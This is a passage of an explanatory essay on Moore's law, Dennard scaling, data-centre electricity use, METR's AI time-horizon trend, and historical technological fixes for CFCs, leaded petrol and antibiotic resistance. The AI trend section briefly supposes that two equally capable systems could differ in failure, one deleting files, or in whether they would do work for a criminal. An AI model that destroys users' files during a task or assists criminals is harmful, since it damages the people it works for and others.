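By 1975, the most complex chips had roughly met Moore's forecast. Moore (1975) worked out where the growth had come from in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 multiplies the number of components by about 65,000. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness, meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring.

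Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer. But once designers have filled the surface with components, they have little wasted space left to remove, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Excluding cleverness, the 640-fold increase amounts to about 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore predicted that the rate might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

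This forecast had a better basis than the first, because Moore had separated the causes of the trend and asked how long each could last. But he expected the slowdown to come later than it did. He was counting on a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which packed components almost as tightly as possible but failed because it was too sensitive to natural background radiation. The slowdown therefore came almost at once, and chips in the late 1970s held fewer components than he had predicted, although the number did double about every two years.

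The popular figure of 18 months came from people other than Moore, who told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months". Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* credits the figure to David House, an Intel executive. House was describing performance, which would grow faster than the number of transistors because each transistor would also become faster. Halfhill attributes the figure to people taking the midpoint between 12 and 24 months.

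The choice makes an enormous difference over a long period. Halfhill started with 50 transistors in 1965 and calculated how many an economical processor should have had in 2004:

| Doubling time | Transistors predicted for 2004 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 37 million |

Intel's Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors that year, which implies a doubling time of about 22 months. The 24-month version was by far the closest, while a prediction based on the original rate would have been wrong by a factor of more than 200,000. Dave Epstein, another contributor to Microprocessor Report, suggested lengthening the doubling time by six months every ten years. Halfhill liked the idea because a pure exponential curve never levels off and does not show when the real trend will, but he admitted that Epstein's numbers did not quite fit either.

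Moore's law was a series of forecasts that replaced one another as the industry changed. In 1965 it described the cheapest chip. In 1975 Moore plotted the most complex chips on sale, but his graph had no points for 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. By then, his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce had printed the same graph in two popular articles without the label that restricted it to complex circuits, so readers saw what looked like almost twenty years of unbroken growth. By the early 1980s many people took the law to be about memory chips, and later they applied it to processors and their speed. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

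Despite these revisions, the growth was real and steady. The density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. But people changed the forecast often, which makes the law weaker evidence that anyone can forecast technology decades ahead.

### A target that companies paid to reach

Chip makers also used the forecast as a plan. Moore told Scientific American that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they "put the effort in to make it happen". He thought publishing it was the best thing he had ever done for the Japanese chip industry, because it gave companies there a clear idea of where the technology was going.

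Competition from Japan then made it much riskier to fall behind schedule. Around 1980 most American manufacturers were late with the new 64K memory chips because they had tried to introduce techniques intended for the next generation. In earlier years their delay would probably have held up the whole industry. This time Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. Production costs fell quickly as output grew, so latecomers had to match prices that only the leaders could afford to charge. By 1983 Japanese companies held three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Their government had helped by paying about $250 million towards joint research.

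*Moore's Law@50* (2015), by the computer historian David Laws, quotes Intel's former chief executive Craig Barrett as saying in 2002, "We don't adhere to Moore's Law for the hell of it." Barrett called the law a basic expectation that everyone at Intel shared and refused to accept growing difficulty as an excuse for falling behind.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper models growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher produces. If density grows at the same rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. An 18-fold rise is slightly more than four doublings, so over roughly four decades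 the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

The result depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress. A critic could reasonably object to calling this a fall in productivity, because going from one billion transistors to two billion adds far more than going from one thousand to two thousand. Either way, anyone who expects the doublings to continue must expect somebody to pay for more researchers each time.

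Factory costs followed the same pattern. In 1997 Moore said that people had once worried that only a couple of companies could afford a billion-dollar factory, and that Intel now had one in Albuquerque that had cost $2.7 billion. Intel was spending $2.5 billion a year on research, and he put the whole industry's spending at $20 billion to $30 billion. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put its investment in three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase since 1997.

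Customers paid for this because each new generation of chips gave them something they wanted, and a manufacturer that fell behind soon lost sales. This is the market mechanism that Simon described, working under nearly ideal conditions. Harms without a price, such as pollution, lack that mechanism, so anyone who expects a remedy for them to improve as fast as chips did needs to say who will pay for the research and for how many decades.

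### What a component count leaves out

Moore's forecast was about components and their cost, but Halfhill found people applying Moore's law to network speeds, digital cameras and even the fortunes of the software company Netscape. More components often brought other benefits, though each benefit had its own causes.

Speed is one example of what Moore's law did not predict. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by an expert committee for the US government, found that the performance of single processors grew by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years and then slowed sharply. Doubling the number of transistors in a processor raised its performance by only about 50 per cent, so designers got much of the remaining growth by making transistors switch more often. When they could no longer do that, the number of transistors kept growing, but performance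 rose more slowly than before.

Software quality is even less closely connected to transistor count. A chip with twice as many transistors may run a faulty program faster, but it will produce the same wrong answers. The count does not measure safety either. A processor has the same number of transistors whether it controls a hospital scanner or a missile, so nobody can tell from that number how much harm a failure would do.

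Some kinds of safety did improve with integration. Moore reported in 1965 that complete circuits on a chip were as free from failure as the best individual transistors, and he cited the Apollo moon programme as proof. Hardware that fails less often is safer in many uses. Manufacturers had a strong reason to make components more reliable, because unreliable ones stop a chip from working, but they had much less reason to prevent harm from a chip that was working perfectly.

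### How shrinking contained heat

Heat is a particularly good test because growth in the number of components could have caused a problem that stopped that growth. Every component turns electricity into heat, and a chip that cannot get rid of the heat fails.

In 1965, Moore considered whether chips would overheat. He wrote that an ordinary high-speed computer shrunk to the volume of its components alone would "glow brightly", but he gave two reasons why chips would not. First, a chip is flat, so each source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. Second, most of the power goes into charging wires and other parts of the circuit, which takes less power when the circuit is small. Smaller circuits could therefore run faster for the same power per unit of area.

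Nine years later a team at IBM turned this observation into exact rules. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, considered what happens if designers divide every length in a transistor by the same number, κ (the Greek letter kappa), and divide the voltage by κ too. They also have to add more impurities to the silicon so that the smaller transistor behaves like the original. The effects are as follows:

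- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of the original area, so κ² times as many fit on the chip.
- Each transistor switches κ times as fast.
- The current falls to 1/κ. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so each transistor uses 1/κ² of the original power.
- The power per unit of area is κ² × 1/κ² = 1, which means that it does not change.

A new generation of chips typically used a κ of about 1.4. Manufacturers could then double the number of transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast without the chip producing more heat. Dennard's team tested the rules with a κ of 5 by comparing transistors that had a critical length of five thousandths of a millimetre to others of one thousandth. The measurements agreed closely with the predictions. The team concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

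The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. Manufacturers got this remedy almost free, because they wanted smaller transistors for other reasons and the physics of those transistors also limited the heat.

Earlier chips used circuits that drew power constantly, and by the early 1980s heat was becoming a serious design problem. Manufacturers solved it in the mid-1980s by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when a transistor is changing state. The National Research Council estimated that the switch cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30. An optimist could fairly cite CMOS as a remedy that arrived in time.

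### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard and his colleagues had reported one exception to their rules. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but some electrons always have enough heat energy to get over it, so a little current leaks through even when the transistor is off. How fast this leakage grows as the barrier gets lower depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. They considered cooling the chip in proportion, but found that this would upset another rule. They wrote that anyone who wanted chips to work at room temperature had to accept that this behavior would not scale.

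Leakage hardly mattered for about thirty years. Designers lower the barrier when they lower the voltage, and according to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the barrier drops. The barrier was originally around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Lowering it to 400 millivolts would multiply leakage by about 10,000. In the early 2000s, leakage became large enough to affect a chip's total power, and designers largely stopped lowering the voltage.

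The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules, this energy fell to 1/κ³ of its previous value with each generation. If the voltage stays the same, it falls only to 1/κ. A chip with κ² times as many transistors, each switching κ times as often, then produces κ² times as much heat, which is double when κ is 1.4.

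Chips were already close to about 130 watts, the most that air could cool. Designers had used up the safety margin in the 1990s by raising clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, faster than Dennard's rules allowed. The National Research Council estimated that, if built with the same technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as the earlier i486 but use 23 times as much power. Computer makers were competing on speed, so a company that kept its chips cooler would have looked slower.

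Clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers instead put several slower processors on each chip, which limits heat but speeds up only programs whose work can be divided into parts. Programmers had to rewrite a lot of software to benefit. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and by 2010 both Intel and AMD were selling processors with more than a billion. Moore's law still described the number of transistors, but the yearly gains in clock speed that many buyers expected from it had ended.

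Switching to a better type of circuit had solved the heat problem before, but that option was not available this time. The National Research Council noted that many of the devices researchers were developing to replace CMOS transistors also control electrons with an energy barrier, so they would face their own power limits.

Halfhill wrote in 2004 that there was every reason to expect better ways of controlling power. He was partly right. The chip designer Bill Dally, in remarks published by insideHPC, said that each generation of chips used to improve performance per watt by a factor of 2.8 but now improved it by only about 1.3. The first figure is close to what Dennard's rules predict, since 1.4 cubed is about 2.7. Designers have also found other savings over longer periods. New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) reports that the energy efficiency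 of computers doubled about every 2.6 years after 2000, more slowly than before. A study of high-performance machines from 2008 to 2023 found a doubling every 2.29 years.

Engineers contained the heat, but doing so slowed progress and greatly changed how people write programs. They could accept slower progress because a hot chip harms its owner first, by shutting down or failing, and its manufacturer loses sales.

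### Efficiency and total electricity use

More efficient computers can still increase total electricity use, which is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes. Moore's law does not limit the number of operations. At a celebration of the law's fiftieth year, Intel's chief executive Brian Krzanich said the company's chips had become 90,000 times as energy-efficient as its first ones (quoted in Fortune, 2015). If people now do more than 90,000 times as many operations, they use more energy than before.

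Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run websites and AI systems, show both possibilities. Eric Masanet and colleagues, in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020), found that computing in data centres rose by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6 per cent, to about 205 terawatt-hours a year. The energy used for each unit of computing therefore fell by about 84 per cent, or 20 per cent a year. These efficiency gains prevented the runaway growth in electricity use that some people had predicted in the 2000s.

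Better chips account for only part of the energy saving. Companies also ran several jobs on machines that had previously stood idle, and moved their work from small server rooms to large data centres that waste less energy on cooling. Much of that saving can happen only once, when a company closes its inefficient server room.

Data centres' total electricity use has since risen. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this had grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017. It expected use to reach around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause of the growth. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that consumption doubled in six years.

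A doubling of efficiency every 2.29 years is an improvement of about 35 per cent a year. Electricity use falls if the amount of computing grows more slowly than that, and rises if it grows faster. Efficiency can encourage that growth, because it makes each operation cheaper. Chip efficiency alone therefore could not have shown whether total consumption was about to stay flat, as it did after 2010, or double. How much harm any extra electricity use does also depends on how power companies generate it, which chip designers do not control.

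### Trend lines for AI

Forecasters now draw similar curves for AI. The best known comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

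As with chips, the forecast depends heavily on which of the two rates is used. If one system has a time horizon of 16 hours, a system released a year later would have a horizon of about 52 hours at the slower rate and about 275 hours at the faster one. The measurements are also becoming less certain, because the newest systems are starting to exceed the range the test can measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

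Even a perfectly accurate curve would measure only capability. A time horizon of 16 hours means that a system succeeds at half of the tasks of that length. Two systems with the same time horizon could still differ greatly in how they fail at the other half, where one might make harmless mistakes and the other might delete files. They could also differ in whether they would refuse to do the same work for a criminal.

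Making AI more capable may also make it safer in some ways, just as shrinking transistors once kept their heat under control. A system that understands instructions better will probably make fewer mistakes in following them, and companies can sell that improvement. But Dennard's team could explain why shrinking a transistor had this effect on heat, and could identify the part of the explanation that would not scale. A forecast that AI will become safer at the rate it becomes more capable would need a comparable explanation and a separate measure of how much protection safety research provides, and METR's curve includes neither.

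## Why some technological harms were fixed and others were not

Chip makers paid for decades of research because customers rewarded each improvement. Customers offer no such reward for fixing many of the harms that technology causes, yet people have ended some of them. Refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, lead in petrol and antibiotic-resistant bacteria are useful to compare because scientists warned of each harm early, but the outcomes were very different.

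### Weinberg's technological fix

According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that social problems exist because many people behave in ways that harm society. Solving one requires persuading them all to behave differently, whereas solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. He therefore looked for inventions that would remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or at least make it easier to solve.

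He took one example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. A safer car reduces deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving, and it protects even people who insist on driving drunk. Another was the intrauterine contraceptive device, which a woman has to accept only once, whereas she must remember to take a pill every day. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) describes an example from before the idea had its name, a story about streetcars that Howard Scott, leader of the Technocracy movement between the wars, liked to tell. Passengers kept falling off the crowded outside platforms despite laws and public warnings, so engineers built streetcars without platforms.

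Weinberg's own forecasts did less well. He expected huge nuclear plants to be desalinating seawater on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Desalination spread, but mostly through other methods and without nuclear power. Johnston recounts that Weinberg also thought cigarette filters were obviously better than laws or health campaigns. Smokers compensated for the filters by inhaling more deeply, and in 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised the risk of one common type of lung cancer.

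Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", admitted that such fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. He also accepted that putting a fix into effect takes social action, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought it could give reformers more options and more time. He therefore did not believe that innovation alone could be relied on, since reformers would still have to use that time to act.

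The term "technology fix" now also covers technical solutions to harms that an earlier technology caused. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes a copper smelter in Montana that began poisoning cattle with arsenic in 1902. In 1923 its owner, the Anaconda Company, installed a device that used electric charge to pull dust out of the smoke. Arsenic emissions fell to about a third, which by some estimates still left 25 tons a day. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to makers of insecticide, who spread it over farmland in the American South. When the smelter closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic dust remained, and the US government later moved the residents of a nearby village.

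Hight and Norbisrath regard the device as neutral and blame such failures on what people expect of it. That is partly fair, because the device did clean the smoke. But nobody had to pay for what happened to the arsenic afterwards, so the company had little reason to look for a better remedy.

### Three rules for telling when a fix will work

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a test in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They compared vaccination, which has made great progress against disease, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no method that clearly beats the others. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, sets out the three rules they drew from the comparison:

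1. The technology must largely contain the link between cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

A vaccine meets all three of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes. It contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works in a badly run health system as well as in a good one. Its effect is easy to measure, for example by counting measles cases before and after its introduction. Researchers have also had a working vaccine to improve for more than two centuries, and the first one came from folk wisdom and trial and error rather than basic research. The success of a reading method, by contrast, depends on the teacher, the child and the school. Sarewitz and Nelson argued that results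 are much harder to improve when knowledge works only through training, incentives and organisation. For problems that don't meet the rules, they advised describing the research honestly as a long-term search with "a significant chance of failure", as quoted in Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a theory to explain it or a standard device to improve, so it broke at least two of the rules. Almudi and colleagues prefer to use the rules for screening. Experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores into one measure of promise. Yet they also propose that a zero on any one rule should make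 the whole measure zero. The battery would therefore have been rejected if strict experts had given it a zero on any rule it broke.

Sarewitz and Nelson's own use of their rules raises a similar doubt. According to Hill, they concluded that climate change research would do better to concentrate on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air than on low-carbon energy. Such machines do seem to pass the first two rules, because the carbon they capture is easy to measure. But since 2008 solar power has become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while air capture remains tiny and expensive. A defender of the rules could answer that the silicon solar cell was the sort of technical core that the third rule recommends. That may be right, but then two careful people can apply the same rules to the same problem and reach opposite conclusions.

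### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which neither burn nor poison people at ordinary concentrations. Midgley demonstrated this to chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

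CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, which also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine is unchanged and can repeat the cycle, a small amount can destroy much of the ozone that protects people from skin cancer.

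The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within about five years, which was easy because pump bottles and other propellants already existed. There was no cheap replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. The chemical company DuPont looked for one in the 1970s and then cut back the work. In 1986 it said that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to sell substitutes, and that it could have them ready in about five years if that changed.

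British scientists discovered the ozone hole, the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units. The lowest reading over Antarctica, according to NASA, fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They later agreed to end it almost completely by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change through a common fund.

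Research on substitutes for CFCs rose sharply after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in 1987. The economist Eugénie Dugoua found this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned likely substitutes and comparing them with those on similar chemicals. The treaty therefore created most of the demand for the technical remedy.

The main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. Over a century, the most common one traps about 1,400 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFC it usually replaced traps around 10,000 times as much, so the switch still reduced the warming from each kilogram leaked. Governments agreed to cut HFCs as well in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, expects this to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming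 by the end of the century. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into an acid that persists in water, and regulators are studying how much that matters.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old gases stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the winds circling Antarctica were unusually strong.

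Estimates of when the Antarctic ozone hole will disappear have moved later. A 2022 international assessment gave about 2066, with 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world. In 2025, American government scientists still expected the late 2060s, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The latest estimate, in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), is the 2070s. One possible reason is leakage of chemicals that factories use as raw materials, which the treaty largely exempts. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade. The next international assessment should give a fuller answer and is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

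If the 2070s estimate is right, the ozone layer will recover about a century after Molina and Rowland's warning. Even a successful remedy can leave people exposed to a harm for a lifetime.

### Lead in petrol

Midgley also developed leaded petrol. Car engines of the time "knocked" when part of the fuel exploded too early, which wasted power and could damage the engine. In 1921 he found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped this, and the new fuel went on sale in February 1923.

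Lead was a well-known poison, and the additive soon killed workers. Five died in October 1924 after exposure at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, and others died at plants elsewhere. The company suspended sales while a government committee investigated the danger. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further study, and sales resumed in 1926.

Engineers already knew other ways to stop knocking. Refiners could raise the quality of the petrol or add ethanol, which Midgley himself had tested. Ethanol worked but had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, whereas a few grams of lead per gallon were enough. As the historian William Kovarik has stressed, General Motors could also patent the use of tetraethyl lead as an additive but had no such claim on ordinary alcohol. The alternatives were workable but more expensive, and the companies that chose lead did not pay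 for any illness among people who breathed the exhaust.

For the next forty years, most of the research on lead's effects came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory depended on industry money. He argued that the human body naturally contains some lead and that critics should first prove harm at ordinary levels. This placed the burden of proof on people who had no funds for the research. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth, showed that the levels Kehoe called natural were far higher than those of earlier times.

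The catalytic converter finally opened the market to unleaded petrol. A US law of 1970 required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from exhausts by 90 per cent. They could do this with a converter, but lead ruins the catalyst, so the Environmental Protection Agency made petrol stations offer unleaded fuel from 1974. The agency also began reducing the lead in ordinary petrol to protect health, and refiners fought that rule in court until 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in petrol lead. This gave regulators much better evidence than they had started with, and in the mid-1980s they cut the limit on lead in petrol by another nine tenths.

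The United States banned leaded petrol for road cars in 1996. More than 100 countries still sold it in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme started a campaign to end its use. Innospec, the last big producer of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, 98 years after it first went on sale. Many small propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

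Leaded petrol did great harm during that century, even though society survived it. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. That total depends on uncertain estimates of how lead affects intelligence at low doses. But even a much smaller loss would outweigh the few cents per gallon it would have cost refiners to make good petrol without lead.

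### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics become less effective as more people use them, whereas a better refrigerant keeps working however many people use it. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, and hospitals were struggling with them within a few years.

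Companies found most of the main families of antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, largely by testing substances from soil microbes. For a while, new drugs arrived fast enough that doctors could switch to one when an older drug failed, and people came to expect such replacements.

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project, a large academic collaboration, estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that those patients would have lived if ordinary drugs had worked on their infections. It estimated that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths. The project forecast that deaths caused by resistance would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 and total 39 million from 2025 to 2050. An earlier British review led by the economist Jim O'Neill had warned of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, a widely quoted figure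 based on rougher methods. The newer forecast is lower but still shows deaths rising as the population ages.

Few new antibacterial drugs are being developed. The World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier. Only 15 qualified as innovative, and five worked against at least one of the bacteria it ranks as most dangerous. Most products in clinical trials fail, so few of these will reach patients.

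Some technological harms have not been fixed partly because the science is difficult. GlaxoSmithKline ran about 70 large searches for new antibiotics between 1995 and 2001 and found five promising compounds. Many dangerous bacteria have an extra outer membrane that keeps drugs out, and others pump them back out.

The other cause is that a new antibiotic may not earn back what it cost to develop. Doctors should keep a powerful new antibiotic in reserve for patients whom older drugs cannot help, since each use gives bacteria another chance to adapt. Suppose 10,000 patients a year need such a drug and each course costs $5,000. Sales come to $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years of patent protection, before manufacturing and marketing costs. Developing a drug, including the failed attempts, can easily cost more than that. Sales of a blood pressure medicine are not limited in this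 way, because patients take it every day for decades and doctors have no reason to hold it back.

Shareholders in the Californian company Achaogen lost nearly everything even though it developed a new antibiotic, as people who rely on innovation hope companies will. US regulators approved the drug, plazomicin, in June 2018, but it brought in less than $1 million that year. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

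Governments have started to pay for antibiotics to be available, instead of paying for the amount used. In 2022 the health service in England agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however much its doctors prescribed. England is a small part of the world market, so this covers a fraction of what a developer needs. Governments and non-profit organisations also support drugs during development. The US government supported GSK's gepotidacin, which in 2025 became the first pill from a new class of antibiotics for common urinary infections in nearly thirty years, and a non-profit organisation ran the main trial of a new drug for gonorrhoea.

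The *Lancet* project estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, while new drugs against the group of bacteria that is hardest to treat could prevent about 11 million. The two figures do not count quite the same deaths, but the gap is wide. Much of the remaining work is getting known medicines, clean water and vaccines to people who lack them.

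### The three cases compared

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1974 | 1924 | 1945 |
| Remedy available | 1970s for sprays, about 1990 for refrigerators | From the start, at a higher price | New drugs regularly until the 1980s, fewer since |
| Who paid | Makers and buyers, with aid to poorer countries | Refiners and drivers | Taxpayers, charities and investors |
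| What forced adoption | A treaty with trade restrictions | Catalytic converters, then health rules | No comparable rule |
| Time from warning to near-complete end of use | 22 years in rich countries, 36 elsewhere | 97 years | Unfinished after 81 years |

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules do not explain well why some of these harms were fixed sooner than others. Unleaded petrol meets all the rules, because it contains no lead to emit, blood tests measure the benefit, and refineries already existed. Yet it took far longer to be adopted than CFC substitutes, which were harder to develop. The rules help predict whether a remedy will work once people use it, but the delay with unleaded petrol was in getting it adopted.

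Who stood to gain from a fix explains the difference better. DuPont made CFCs but could also make the substitutes, and a treaty banning the old product gave it a protected market for a new, more expensive one. The makers of tetraethyl lead had nothing to sell to drivers who bought unleaded petrol, so they fought to keep their market in every country. Antibiotics are best used sparingly, which limits how much their makers can sell.

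### How prices and rules direct research

The British economist John Hicks gave the first clear account of why inventors work on some problems and neglect others. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he argued that a change in the relative prices of labour, capital and other inputs is "itself a spur to invention". Inventors look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. If wages rise faster than the price of machines, for example, they design machines that need fewer workers. Economists call this induced innovation, and Simon's argument about raw materials is a version of it.

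W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a company wants to cut its total costs and does not care which input it saves. A pound saved on wages is worth as much as a pound saved on fuel, so expensive labour alone does not make it rational to prefer labour-saving research. Hicks's conclusion still follows if an expensive input also makes up a large share of total costs, because a given percentage saving is then worth more, or if saving it is no harder than saving something else.

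The evidence mostly supports Hicks. David Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that inventors filed more patents for energy-saving technologies when energy prices rose, with more than half of the effect coming within about five years. He also found that researchers did more where earlier work had left something useful to build on.

Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous built both ideas into a model in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Their economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal. Each scientist chooses which of the two technologies to improve and earns the profit from a better machine. Three things affect that choice:

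- The price effect draws scientists to the more backward input, because it is scarcer and sells at a higher price.
- The market size effect draws them to the input that employs more workers and so buys more machines.
- The productivity effect draws them to the more advanced technology, because they build on what is already there.

When the two inputs are good substitutes, buyers flock to the cheaper one and the price effect loses. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, and leaving out a small correction for progress made in the same period, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

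(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

Here A_c and A_d are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, and α is the share of machines in production. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when their relative price changes.

Suppose α is one third, ε is 3 and the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one. The exponent is then 4/3, and one half to that power is 0.40, so a scientist who chooses clean research earns 40 per cent as much as one who chooses dirty research. Every scientist therefore chooses the dirty technology, and its lead grows. To draw scientists to clean research, a government would have to make it about 2.5 times as rewarding as it is now. If the government waits ten years while dirty productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, it will have to make clean research about 3.3 times as rewarding.

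By the same formula, once policy has pushed the clean technology ahead, the ratio exceeds one and scientists prefer clean research without a subsidy. In the model, temporary support is enough to avoid an environmental disaster if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in the example, and the environment starts in a good enough state. With weaker substitutes, growth keeps increasing demand for the dirty input even after research has switched, so the support has to be permanent. The best policy combines a carbon tax to address pollution with a subsidy for clean research to address the dirty technology's head start. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be much higher.

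How reassuring this is depends on ε. Jean-Charles Hourcade and colleagues objected that the 2012 paper assumed values that were too high. Chris Papageorgiou and colleagues later used industry data to estimate ε at about 2 for electricity and close to 3 for other industries, both above the threshold. But such estimates come from economies where fossil fuels still supply power when the wind drops, and switching the last part of the supply to clean energy may be harder.

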